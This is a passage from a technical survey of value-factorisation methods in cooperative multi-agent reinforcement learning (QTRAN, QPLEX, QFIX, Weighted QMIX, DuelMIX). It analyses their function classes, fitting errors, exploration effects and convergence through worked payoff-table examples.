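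Son and colleagues found that this looseness can make training unstable, so they also proposed a stricter version, QTRAN-alt. It requires that, for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, the shifted sum equal the joint Q for at least one of that agent's actions.

Researchers disagree about whether QTRAN covers the whole IGM class. Son and colleagues argue that multiplying all the utilities by a small positive number preserves each agent's ranking of actions but makes the sum nearly flat, so that it stays above the joint Q everywhere except at the maximum. With finitely many histories and actions, this works for every function in the class. But according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies the IGM condition, not that it can represent every function that does. In *Fixing Incomplete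 Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Bhati and colleagues object that the argument establishes only that one suitable rescaling exists.

The larger problem is that QTRAN's penalties encourage consistency without guaranteeing it, so QTRAN only approximates the IGM class. The joint network can learn values outside the class, and the agents may then choose actions that don't maximize these values. In the coin game, the penalties can't all reach zero if the joint Q is correct.

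### QPLEX builds the condition into the network

*QPLEX* (2020) avoids penalties by using a formula that always satisfies the IGM condition. It first splits each utility into its maximum, $V_i(\tau_i)$, and an *advantage*, $A_i(\tau_i,a_i) = Q_i(\tau_i,a_i) - V_i(\tau_i)$, which is zero for the agent's best action and negative for any worse one. It then rescales both parts by a positive weight $w_i(\boldsymbol\tau)$, adds a bias $b_i(\boldsymbol\tau)$ to the first part, and combines everything:

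$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = \sum_i \big[w_i(\boldsymbol\tau)V_i(\tau_i) + b_i(\boldsymbol\tau)\big] + \sum_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)\,w_i(\boldsymbol\tau)A_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are also positive, and they can depend on the whole joint action. The second sum is zero when every agent picks its best action and negative when any agent deviates, so the individual choices always maximise the joint Q.

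The method is flexible because the $\lambda_i$ can differ for every combination of deviations. In the payoff table above, suppose each agent has an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. The first sum is 8. If only agent 2 deviates from A, the value must fall by 20, so $\lambda_2 = 20$. If both agents deviate, it must fall by 8, so each $\lambda_i$ can be 4. An additive function can't represent this, because if each deviation alone lowers the value by 20, both together lower it by 40. A monotonic function can't either, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B.

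The same construction works for any function in the IGM class. With every $w_i$ set to 1, the biases can be chosen so that the first sum equals the maximum. If $k$ agents deviate and the value must fall by $d$, setting each deviating agent's $\lambda_i$ to $d/k$ divided by the size of its advantage produces that fall. QPLEX therefore covers the full class exactly, provided its weights can be any positive functions. Trained on the payoff table, it came within about 0.2 of every entry.

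Neural networks can only approximate those weights. Baisero and colleagues point out that the required weights can jump abruptly, so theorems about approximating continuous functions don't apply. A weaker theorem covers all measurable functions, which in practice means any value function someone might want to learn. QPLEX can still fail in training, as it does on some predator-prey tasks.

### A simpler formula for the same class

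Baisero and colleagues argue that QPLEX is needlessly complicated. For instance, it multiplies each advantage by two positive weights, $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$, where one would do. They propose

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = w(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)\,f(A_1,\dots,A_n) + b(\boldsymbol\tau)$$

where $w$ is any positive function, $b$ is any function, and $f$ is zero if all the advantages are zero and negative otherwise. A plain sum of the advantages is a suitable $f$.

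The formula satisfies the IGM condition because its value is $b(\boldsymbol\tau)$ when every agent picks a best action and lower when any agent doesn't. It can also represent any target function in the class. To show this, let $b$ be the target's maximum at each joint history. For a joint action with $f \neq 0$, let $w$ be the target's value minus that maximum, divided by $f$. That difference and $f$ are both negative, so $w$ is positive and the formula reproduces the target. Where $f = 0$, the target is at its maximum and $w$ doesn't matter.

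Working with sets also revealed an error in the QPLEX paper's restatement of the IGM condition in terms of advantages. The restatement allows the matching payoff, which violates IGM because both agents are indifferent between two actions but the joint value falls if their actions differ. QPLEX's formula rules this case out, so the error doesn't affect the method.

The formula leads to a family of methods called QFIX, which extend an existing method by using its joint advantage as $f$. The version that Baisero and colleagues tested, Q+FIX, keeps the original joint Q and adds a correction:

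$$Q_{\text{+FIX}} = Q_{\text{old}} + w\,A_{\text{old}} + b, \qquad w > -1$$

Here $Q_{\text{old}}$ might come from VDN or QMIX, and $A_{\text{old}}$ is $Q_{\text{old}}$ minus its maximum. During training, the method blocks gradients from flowing through $A_{\text{old}}$ in the correction. Blocking them improves performance considerably, though nobody fully understands why. It also means that the correction affects the utilities only by changing the prediction error. For a given error, the utilities receive the same update as in the original method.

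Q+FIX was tested on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark with randomised units, using teams of 5, 10 and 20 for each of three races and five runs per scenario. Adding the correction to VDN or QMIX raised their average reward to QPLEX's level or slightly above, without the sudden drops seen with QPLEX in some scenarios. QPLEX had a lower win rate than plain VDN and QMIX, whereas Q+FIX did well on both reward and win rate.

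Extra parameters don't explain the gain. The corrected VDN needed less than a sixth as many mixing parameters as QPLEX. Ordinary QMIX performed similarly with a mixing network about four times larger, and the corrected QMIX performed similarly with roughly half its usual mixing parameters.

The second benchmark was Overcooked, a cooking game, with five kitchen layouts and 20 runs each. Q+FIX variants matched or beat VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learners in every layout, with the largest gains in the harder ones. This comparison didn't include QPLEX. QMIX did worse than VDN in some layouts, perhaps because the agents can complete these tasks without close coordination.

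### The theory uses histories, but the code uses states

The IGM condition concerns values that depend on the agents' joint history, but most implementations of QMIX and QPLEX feed the true state into the mixing network. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2025) examine whether the theory still holds when the state replaces the history in this way in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

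The best action given the state can differ from the best action given what the agents know. Suppose a team can either guess the result of a coin flip that nobody has seen, receiving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or pass and receive 0.7 for certain. In each state, the correct guess is worth more than passing. But the agents don't know the state, so a guess is worth only 0.5 on average and they should pass. Marchesini and colleagues therefore restate the IGM condition using the value averaged over states given the joint history, $\mathbb E_{s\mid\boldsymbol\tau}[Q(\boldsymbol\tau,s,\mathbf a)]$.

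They prove that QMIX and QPLEX still satisfy the condition. The utilities don't depend on the state, and the mixing network can't change which joint action is best, so the same joint action has the highest value in every state and therefore in any average over states. An earlier version of the paper by Marchesini and colleagues adds that satisfying the condition doesn't make the methods unbiased, because the limits on the mixing network are a large source of bias. The proof doesn't apply to Weighted QMIX, whose theory assumes that agents see the full state.

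QPLEX loses its full coverage of the IGM class if its weights and biases depend on the state instead of the joint history. For example, suppose each of two agents may have seen a green light earlier, and the current state doesn't record this. The best achievable value can still depend on what they saw, since they may act on it later. But the weights and biases are the same whatever the agents saw, so QPLEX's first sum adds a number that depends on agent 1's memory to one that depends on agent 2's. This sum can't equal 1 when both saw the light and 0 otherwise, because an additive function can't represent AND.

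The StarCraft version of Q+FIX has the same limitation, because Baisero and colleagues gave its $w$ and $b$ only the state, to match the other implementations. Its gains there show that a more flexible mixing network helped, but not that covering the whole class would help. In Overcooked the agents see the full state, so the limitation doesn't arise.

Giving the mixing network both the state and the joint history restores full coverage. Marchesini and colleagues' DuelMIX does this, and also has each agent learn $V_i$ and $A_i$ separately instead of computing both from one utility. On SMACLite, a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft battles, DuelMIX had the highest average return on most of the seven maps. Since DuelMIX makes both changes, we can't tell from this result how much the wider function class contributed.

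They also tested whether the state is useful at all, by replacing it with random noise or a constant vector on three of the maps. The table gives average returns, where 20 means that the team defeated every enemy:

| Method | Extra input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5s10z | 7sz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | state | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| | noise | 12.4 | 9.2 | 12.7 |
| | constant | 11.4 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| QPLEX | state | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
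| | noise | 13.9 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| | constant | 14.4 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| DuelMIX | state | 18.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| | noise | 17.2 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| | constant | 17.0 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

Marchesini and colleagues take the results as evidence against the common belief that the state improves performance. Their interpretation holds for 5s10z, where QPLEX with a constant input reached 18.3 after further tuning, and QMIX recovered to 14.7. On the other two maps, every method in the table did better with the state, and QMIX lost 3.6 to 4.7 points without it.

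Covering the full IGM class also wasn't enough to solve Box Pushing, a harder task in which two agents on a 30-by-30 grid each see only the cell in front of them. The team earns 100 for pushing a large box to the goal together, but only 10 for a small box that one agent can push alone. It loses 10 if an agent pushes the large box by itself. With the older methods, the agents wandered until one of them delivered a small box. With DuelMIX, they went straight to the small boxes and pushed them at the same time, but left the large box where it was.

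## Analysis of a single update: the best factored fit to a function it cannot hold

At each update, a learner such as VDN or QMIX fits its joint Q to a set of targets. If the function class can't represent the targets, the fit is a compromise that may rank the wrong joint action highest. A game with a single move isolates this fitting step because the targets are the payoffs.

Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Neither the additive nor the monotonic form can represent this payoff table, though both can represent functions that are highest at (A, A).

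### The additive fit is built from averages

If all nine joint actions are weighted equally, the additive function with the smallest squared error gives each cell its row mean plus its column mean minus the grand mean. Row A has a mean of −5.33, the other two rows have a mean of −4, and the column means are the same. The grand mean is −4.44. The fit therefore values (A, A) at −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, the cells where only one agent chooses A at −4.89, and the cells where neither does at −3.56. It ranks the best joint action, (A, A), last, so both agents choose B or C and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

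The same rule explains VDN's error in the two-step game described earlier. The best joint action there is worth 8, but its row and column means are both 4.5 and the grand mean is 2.5, so the additive fit gives it a value of 6.5, close to the 6.51 that VDN learned.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, extend the rule to any number of agents and to unequal weights. Let $y(s,\mathbf a)$ be the target for joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$, and let the averages follow the frequencies of actions in the training data. When every agent sees the state, the best additive fit has the utilities

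$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a}\big[y(s,\mathbf a)\big] + w_i(s)$$

$\mathbf a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of agent $i$'s partners. The terms $w_i(s)$ can be any numbers that sum to zero across agents, so they affect neither the joint Q nor any agent's choice.

Their proof uses matrix algebra, but a shorter argument gives the same result. At the best fit, the errors must average zero over the data in which agent $i$ took action $a_i$, because if they didn't, shifting $Q_i(a_i)$ would reduce the squared error. If the agents acted independently, the partners' utilities have the same average whichever action agent $i$ took, so $Q_i(a_i)$ must equal the average target for $a_i$ minus a constant. The utilities must sum to $\mathbb E[y]$ on average, and giving each agent an equal share of that average produces the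 formula.

The argument assumes that the data came from agents that chose their actions independently and tried every action. The general version of the theorem also assumes that each agent's observation reveals the full state. Wang and colleagues show that a closed form without either assumption would solve a much wider family of least-squares problems, which has no known general formula.

Neural networks trained on the payoff table come very close to this solution. Wang and colleagues obtained −6.23, −4.90 and −3.57 from VDN, and a VDN with roughly as many parameters as QPLEX did no better.

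The formula also shows that the ranking of actions depends on the behaviour policy. If each agent chooses A with probability $p$, then A earns an average of $20p - 12$ and the other actions earn $-12p$. The additive fit ranks A first only if $p$ exceeds 3/8. Uniformly random agents choose A one third of the time, slightly below this threshold. The ranking can change during training as the agents' behaviour changes.

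### Credit assignment as an explanation of additive learning

Because the whole team receives one reward, each agent must work out how much its own action contributed, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. Wang and colleagues argue that additive learners work well because they solve this problem implicitly. The first term of the formula is the average value of an agent's action over its partners' behaviour, and the second is a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Fitting the sum to the team's target produces these utilities, so nobody has to design individual rewards.

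If the target is additive, the averages rank every agent's actions correctly. If it isn't, they rank an action by how well it does with the partners' typical behaviour, which causes relative overgeneralisation. The averaging that makes additive learners effective in one game therefore makes them avoid A in the other.

The formula also does not explain why additive learners should beat agents that learn separately. An independent Q-learner fits its own utility directly to the team's target and ignores its partners, so it too learns the average target for each action. With the same targets and unlimited data from agents acting independently, it would rank its actions in the same order as the additive learner.

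The sum has an advantage when data are limited. Suppose the team earns 10 points if agent 2 acts and 1 more if agent 1 acts. For an independent learner controlling agent 1, the 10 points are noise. After 400 random plays, its estimate of agent 1's 1-point contribution still has a standard error of about 0.5. An additive learner can attribute the 10 points to agent 2, and it can determine the whole table from samples of any three of the four joint actions.

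Wang and colleagues compare the formula with a method designed for credit assignment, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a separate policy for each agent with the help of a central network, the *critic*, that estimates the value of joint actions without splitting it into parts. Agent $i$ learns from the difference

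$$A_i(s,\mathbf a) = Q(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \tau_i)\,Q(s,a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy. The baseline averages over the agent's own possible actions while its partners' actions stay fixed. It builds on *difference rewards*, which compare the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Difference rewards usually require extra simulations and a sensible default, whereas COMA gets its comparison from the critic.

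The additive formula averages over the partners' actions instead of holding them fixed. In the payoff table, when both agents choose at random, COMA gives agent 1 a signal of +13.33 for choosing A if its partner also chooses A, and −8 if its partner chooses B or C. The additive learner uses the same utility for A in all three cases.

COMA's signals for A, however, average −0.89 over the partner's actions, which is also the average payoff of A (−5.33) minus the grand mean (−4.44). The two methods agree on average, up to a constant, and both initially push random agents away from A. COMA's critic can represent the payoff of 8, but the agents choose without seeing each other's actions, so their policies respond to the average signal.

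Wang and colleagues emphasise that the additive fit includes a constant that COMA's signal lacks. If every joint action earns 1 point, COMA's signal is zero for every agent, while the additive fit gives each of the $n$ agents $1/n$. Policy-gradient methods can ignore this constant, but Q-learning needs it because the utilities must add up to the full value when they are used to compute the target for an earlier state.

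### The best monotonic fit

Rashid and colleagues analyse the monotonic form in a similar way in their Weighted QMIX paper. They study an idealised QMIX that updates every joint action in every state, can use any monotonic function and always finds the one with the smallest squared error. They call this fitting step a *projection*. Because the idealised method has enough data, computing power and network capacity, any failure must come from the function class and the loss.

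There can be more than one best fit. For the two-agent matching payoff, Rashid and colleagues present two equally good fits. Each gives a different matching joint action its true value of 1 and the other three joint actions a value of 1/3, for a total squared error of 2/3.

Two more best fits have worse consequences. Each gives one mismatched joint action its true value of 0 and the other three a value of 2/3. The table is monotonic and the total error is again 2/3. But the agents' utilities lead them to choose the other mismatched joint action, whose true value is also 0, so half of the best fits lead to the worst payoff.

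Rashid and colleagues then use the 8/−12 payoff to show that the projection can select the wrong joint action even when the best one is unique. They report a fit with −12 wherever at least one agent chooses A and 0 elsewhere. They explain that raising the value of (A, A) would require larger errors in several other cells.

For this table, the arithmetic doesn't bear that out. The printed fit misses only the payoff of 8, but it misses by 20, so its total squared error is 400. A fit with 8 at (A, A) and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic. It misses eight cells by 6 each, for a total of 288, and its greedy joint action is correct. The table below compares these fits with two others:

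| | Payoff | Best additive fit | Printed monotonic fit | Best fit with A ranked last by both | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −12 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −12 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 400 | 320 | 288 |

Checking every order in which the agents could rank their actions confirms that 288 is the minimum. An exact equal-weight projection would solve this game.

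The general claim survives, because adding another poor action is enough to reverse the result. With four actions each, there are six cells of −12 and nine of 0. A fit that puts (A, A) on top must compromise between them at −4.8, for a total error of 518. If both agents rank A last, the nine zeros can be exact and the error is only 343. More generally, if each agent has $m$ actions besides A, the smallest errors for these two rankings are

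$$\frac{288\,m^2}{m+2} \quad\text{with A first,}\qquad \frac{800\,m}{2m+1} \quad\text{with A last.}$$

The first grows without limit, while the second never reaches 400. With ten actions each, they are about 2,121 and 379. So adding useless alternatives makes the correct choice score worse under the loss, even though the best payoff hasn't changed.

An equal-weight projection can also fail with only three actions. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, had already used this payoff to show it:

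| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best joint action is (A, A), which is worth 10.4. A monotonic fit can match all six payoffs of 10 exactly if it gives the other three cells their average, 3.47. This fit has a total error of 72 and selects a joint action worth 10, so the agents lose only 0.4 points. The paper's proof puts the error of the best monotonic fit that ranks (A, A) highest at 150. That figure assumes that all six payoffs of 10 get the same fitted value. Without this assumption, the error falls to 120, which is still higher than 72. The theorem also covers larger losses, more agents and more actions.

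In these examples, the projection also underestimates the best joint action. It values the one worth 10.4 at 3.47 and, in the four-action game, the one worth 8 at −9.14. Rashid and colleagues prove that this value is exact if the greedy choice is correct, so such underestimates arise only when the agents choose a different joint action. In a longer task, the error also affects the values of earlier states. The greedy value in the four-action game is 0 instead of 8, so a state leading to it would look 8 points worse than it is.

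### Why trained QMIX still fails on the three-action game

In practice, QMIX gets the three-action game wrong. Son and colleagues trained it with completely random exploration and obtained −8.08 in all five cells where at least one agent chooses A, and values near 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues obtained −7.98 in the same five cells, and −8.03 with a larger network. Both groups attribute the failure to QMIX's monotonic form.

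But these values are almost exactly the best fit available when both agents rank A last. Training never found the ranking that allows a better fit. The mixing network should be able to represent either fit, since each has one value when both agents choose from a particular set of actions and a lower value otherwise. So the function class and the equal weights can't be the whole explanation, and part of the problem must lie in the optimisation.

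For agent 1 to reverse its ranking of A and B, its utilities for the two actions must cross, and when they are equal, the fitted rows for A and B are identical. The true rows are (8, −12, −12) and (−12, 0, 0). The best identical rows lie halfway between them, which gives a squared error of 344 on these two rows alone. The same holds for A and C, and for agent 2. Once the total error has fallen below 344, small steps that keep reducing it can never reverse an agent's ranking of A against B or C. Training therefore gets stuck at the fit with error 320, even though a fit with error 288 exists.

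The ranking must form earlier, while the error is still high. QMIX probably first learns something close to the additive fit, which puts A last. The values that Mahajan and colleagues report for QMIX on their own game support this. In that run, the mixing network did no better than a plain sum, with a total squared error of about 116, compared with 115 for the best additive fit and 72 for the monotonic fit described above.

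### Giving the best joint actions more weight

Rashid and colleagues propose changing the equal weights. If only the greedy policy matters, the fit should be accurate at the best joint action and can be less accurate elsewhere. They multiply each squared error by a weight $w(s,\mathbf a)$ and consider two schemes for setting the weight, each with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The *idealised central weighting* gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and every other joint action a weight of $\alpha$. The *optimistic weighting* gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that the fit underestimates and $\alpha$ to the rest. It penalises underestimates more heavily because any underestimated action might be the best one, so it doesn't require knowing which joint action is best.

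Both schemes fix the four-action game when $\alpha$ is 0.1:

| Weighting | Smallest error with A ranked first | Smallest error with A ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 518 | 343 |
| Central, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 52 | 150 |
| Optimistic, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 81 | 150 |

Theorems 1 and 2 of the Weighted QMIX paper make this a general guarantee, one for each weighting: for any joint Q, a small enough $\alpha$ makes the greedy joint action of the fit the true best one. The proof compares two costs. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest value and the next highest. A fit that ranks another joint action first should underestimate the best one by at least $\Delta$, at a cost of at least $\Delta^2$. A fit that gets the best one right makes all its errors at weight $\alpha$, so its cost shrinks with $\alpha$. For a one-step game, the correct fit wins if

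$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta^2}{(\text{range of payoffs})^2 \times (\text{number of joint actions})}$$

No single value of $\alpha$ therefore works for every function. In the four-action game the bound is $64/(400 \times 16) = 0.01$, which is stricter than necessary. For eight agents with six actions each and the same payoff gap and range, the bound falls below one in ten million. Rashid and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.75 in their experiments and found that performance on StarCraft maps dropped considerably if $\alpha$ was too low. The theorems explain why weighting can help, but they don't cover the settings that work in practice.

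There is also a gap in the proof. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that Weighted QMIX can miss the best joint action whatever the value of $\alpha$. A small payoff table shows how this can happen:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 0 |

To make A agent 1's preferred action, a monotonic fit must assign (A, B) a value at least as high as (B, B). Under the central weighting, the smallest error this allows on those two entries is $50\alpha$, from setting both to −5. Another fit keeps the exact values of −10 for (A, B) and 0 for (B, B), and gives (A, A) and (B, A) the same value, slightly below 4. Its error is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is less than $50\alpha$ for every positive $\alpha$.

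The two joint actions tie in the fitted table, but agent 1's utilities don't. B must have the higher utility because its fitted value is higher when agent 2 plays B. Agent 1 therefore plays B, and the team gets 3 instead of 4. The optimistic weighting fails in the same way. The loss can also be larger, since the agents would still choose this joint action under either weighting if its payoff were −2 instead of 3.

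The proof has a gap when such ties occur. One step raises only the fitted value of the best joint action, on the assumption that the table remains monotonic. Here, raising (A, A) above (B, A) would break monotonicity, because agent 1's ranking would then depend on agent 2's action. The argument works if the best fit has a single highest entry.

### Why Weighted QMIX needs a second network

Weighting improves the choice of action by sacrificing accuracy elsewhere, so the fitted values become less suitable as learning targets. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second joint Q, written $\hat Q^*$, whose mixing network has no monotonicity constraint. Both networks learn from the same target:

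$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat Q^*\big(s', \bar{\mathbf a}'\big), \qquad \bar{\mathbf a}' = \arg\max_{\mathbf a'} Q_{\text{mon}}(s',\mathbf a')$$

The monotonic function $Q_{\text{mon}}$ selects a joint action for the next state, and the unrestricted network estimates that action's value. As in QTRAN, this avoids a search over all joint actions.

Separating the two jobs would have helped in the two-step game. The agents trained with VDN chose the wrong table only because VDN undervalued the best joint action. An accurate second network would have valued that joint action at 8 and led the agents to the right table.

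The second network also makes the central weighting practical. Since the best joint action is unknown, the algorithm gives a weight of 1 to the agents' current greedy joint action and to any sampled action whose target exceeds $\hat Q^*$'s estimate for that greedy action, and a weight of $\alpha$ to all others. The optimistic weighting only compares the monotonic estimate with the target.

If the weighted fit always selects the best joint action, the update for $\hat Q^*$ is ordinary Q-learning, and Rashid and colleagues prove that the idealised algorithm converges to the true joint Q. This result has the same problem with ties. On a pursuit task that penalises agents for attacking alone, the algorithm needed both the weighting and the second network.

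Rashid and colleagues point out that QTRAN has the same three components as Weighted QMIX. It chooses actions with an additive function and estimates their values with an unrestricted network. Its penalties act as weights, with a weight of zero for overestimates except at the greedy joint action. The paper also compares Weighted QMIX to actor-critic methods such as COMA, with $\hat Q^*$ as the critic and the monotonic function as the actor. The factored function then only has to rank each agent's actions rather than predict the team's return.

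## Analysis of repeated updates: data distribution, divergence and convergence

The data and targets are fixed within a single update, but over a training run both depend on the agents' current values. These values determine which joint actions the agents try, which can trap a team in a poor joint action. The next state's value also enters the target, which can make an additive learner's values grow without limit.

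### How greedy data entrench a bad choice

In the 8/−12 game, the additive fit ranks A first only if the agents choose it with probability above 3/8, slightly more than the 1/3 of uniformly random play. Suppose the agents explore in the usual *ε-greedy* way, where each picks a random action with probability ε and its favourite otherwise. If neither agent favours A, each chooses it with probability ε/3, which is below the threshold for every ε. Less exploration lowers A's average payoff further. At ε = 0.05, A earns −11.7 on average and B earns −0.2. If both agents favour A, each chooses it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which is above the threshold for any ε below 15/16, so A remains their favourite. The result therefore depends on where the agents start. Training usually begins with ε = 1 and lowers it gradually, so the agents first choose A with probability 1/3, and the fit ranks A below B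 from the first update.

This feedback drives relative overgeneralisation. It also affects agents that learn separately, because each agent attributes its partner's failure to coordinate to its own action. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) treats it as a pathology of such learners and proposes an algorithm to overcome it. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that additive and monotonic learners have the same problem because their limited function classes lead to poor credit assignment.

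The threshold is easy to compute for similar games. If coordinating earns $R$, acting alone costs $c$ and doing nothing earns 0, the additive fit favours acting when

$$p > \frac{c}{R+2c}$$

The pursuit task of Böhmer and colleagues has this structure. Two predators that capture a prey together earn 10, and one that tries alone incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 1/7. Each predator has six actions, so under random play it attempts a capture with probability 1/6, just above the threshold. Once the predators favour other actions, this probability falls to ε/6, which is below the threshold when ε is less than 6/7. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is 1/4, so even random play falls below it.

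Experiments with QMIX show the same pattern. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training it on the pursuit task with eight predators. With a penalty of 2 and ε decaying from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, the predators learned to avoid capturing. They learned to capture when the decay took a million steps or ε stayed at 1. With a penalty of 5, none of these schedules worked. By the calculation above, ε stays above 6/7 for about 7,500 steps of the fast schedule and 150,000 of the slow one. The agreement is only rough evidence for the calculation, because it assumes two agents and an additive learner.

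Low exploration also makes useful data scarce. At ε = 0.05, a pair of predators who both favour other actions make about 238 lone attempts for every joint one. The problem grows with the number of agents. In the Climb Game, which *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses as a test, one action gives a high reward only if every agent chooses it. If six agents choose at random among three actions, an agent's five partners all choose that action only once in 243 tries on average.

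More exploration doesn't always lead to the best joint action. Wan and colleagues repeatedly trained an additive learner on a two-agent game, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 1. At ε = 0.4, about 35% of runs settled on the best joint action and 65% on a worse one. Above ε = 0.857, only one outcome remained, as they had calculated. That outcome need not be the best one, and in the 8/−12 game it isn't. Wan and colleagues also state that the monotonic form produces the same fitted values as the additive form. This can't be true in general, because of the two, only the monotonic form can represent the two-agent AND exactly.

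### How additive values can grow without limit

When every joint action has its own value, applying a full Q-learning update to two different sets of values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size, where γ is the discount factor. This property, called *γ-contraction*, makes the values converge under repeated updates. An additive fit can destroy it, because least squares minimizes the total squared error but can still increase the largest difference between the two sets.

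In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang and colleagues construct a small task where this happens. Two agents each choose A or B, and the task has two states:

- In the first state, both choosing A earns 1, and different choices earn 0. In either case the agents stay in this state.
- If both choose B in the first state, they earn 0 and move to the second state.
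- In the second state, every action earns 0 and the agents never leave.

The best policy always chooses A and has value $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be the learner's current value for the first state, which is the highest entry in its table for that state. The second state's value shrinks to zero, so we can leave it out. Three of the four joint actions lead back to the first state, so their targets include $\gamma V$.

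If the data contain all four joint actions equally often, we can compute the additive fit from the row and column means as before. Row A has a mean of $\tfrac12 + \gamma V$, row B has a mean of $\tfrac12\gamma V$, and the grand mean is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\gamma V$. The columns have the same means as the rows. This gives:

| Joint action | Target | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | $1+\gamma V$ | $\tfrac34+\tfrac54\gamma V$ |
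| Different choices | $\gamma V$ | $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\gamma V$ |
| Both choose B | $0$ | $-\tfrac14+\tfrac14\gamma V$ |

The additive form can't express that only one combination leads to the dead end. It has to lower the value of B for each agent separately, and it compensates by raising the value of A. The highest entry therefore contains 5/4 of the discounted future value instead of the correct amount, and the next update starts from

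$$V_{\text{new}} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac54\,\gamma V$$

If γ is above 4/5, each update multiplies $V$ by more than 1, so the values diverge. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. The learner's estimate starts at zero, passes 10 on the ninth update and reaches about 2,160 after fifty. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge from any starting point, and found that VDN, which uses neural networks, also diverges on the task.

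The agents still choose correctly here, because A keeps the higher utility even as the values diverge. In a larger task, though, they would overestimate the value of every path into this state. A is never the worse choice, so the monotonic form can represent the target table exactly, and an ideal QMIX would not diverge on this example.

Greedier data reduce the inflation. If each agent chooses B with probability $q$, the same calculation gives

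$$V_{\text{new}} = 1-q^2 + \gamma\,(1+q^2)\,V$$

The extra factor is $1+q^2$ because the additive form misses by an amount that depends on how often both agents choose B. For ε-greedy agents that favour A, $q = \varepsilon/2$. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and the formula gives these results:

| ε | Growth factor per update | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 100.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 132.6 |
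| 0.25 | 1.005 | diverges |
| 0.5 | 1.052 | diverges |
| 1 | 1.238 | diverges |

Wang and colleagues ran the additive learner with these five settings of ε, collecting new data as its policy changed. They report excellent stability at 0.1 and 0.01, but stable values can still be inaccurate. At ε = 0.1, the table shows an overestimate of about a third.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

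The example suggests that additive learners should collect data with their current policy. Wang and colleagues prove that this helps in general, under an idealised version of Q-learning that refits the joint Q completely at each update. They assume a finite number of states, observations that reveal the state to every agent, and enough data to compute the average targets. If ε is small enough, the additive learner has at least one *fixed point* (a set of values that the update leaves unchanged) whose greedy policy is optimal.

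The proof constructs a box in the space of value functions. Every function in the box leads to the optimal policy, and an update never moves a function out of the box, so a learner that starts there keeps choosing optimally. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a box into itself must leave some point unchanged, but this alone doesn't show that the learner's values converge.

The result also does not show that a learner will enter the box. In the 8/−12 game, the additive learner has a good fixed point where both agents favour A and bad ones where neither does, and all of them persist when ε is small. Greedy data therefore stabilise bad policies as well as good ones. Hu and colleagues argue that with an unconstrained mixing network, greedy data instead destabilise solutions that select the wrong action.

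Wang and colleagues prove a much stronger result for the full IGM class. If observations reveal the state and every joint action has positive probability in the data, repeated updates converge to the true optimal values from any starting point. The class can fit every target exactly, so each update is the same as ordinary Q-learning on the full table and is again a γ-contraction. How often each joint action appears no longer matters. When several joint actions tie for best, the argument needs a looser IGM condition that allows the utilities to favour just one of them, because the strict condition excludes tables such as the matching payoff.

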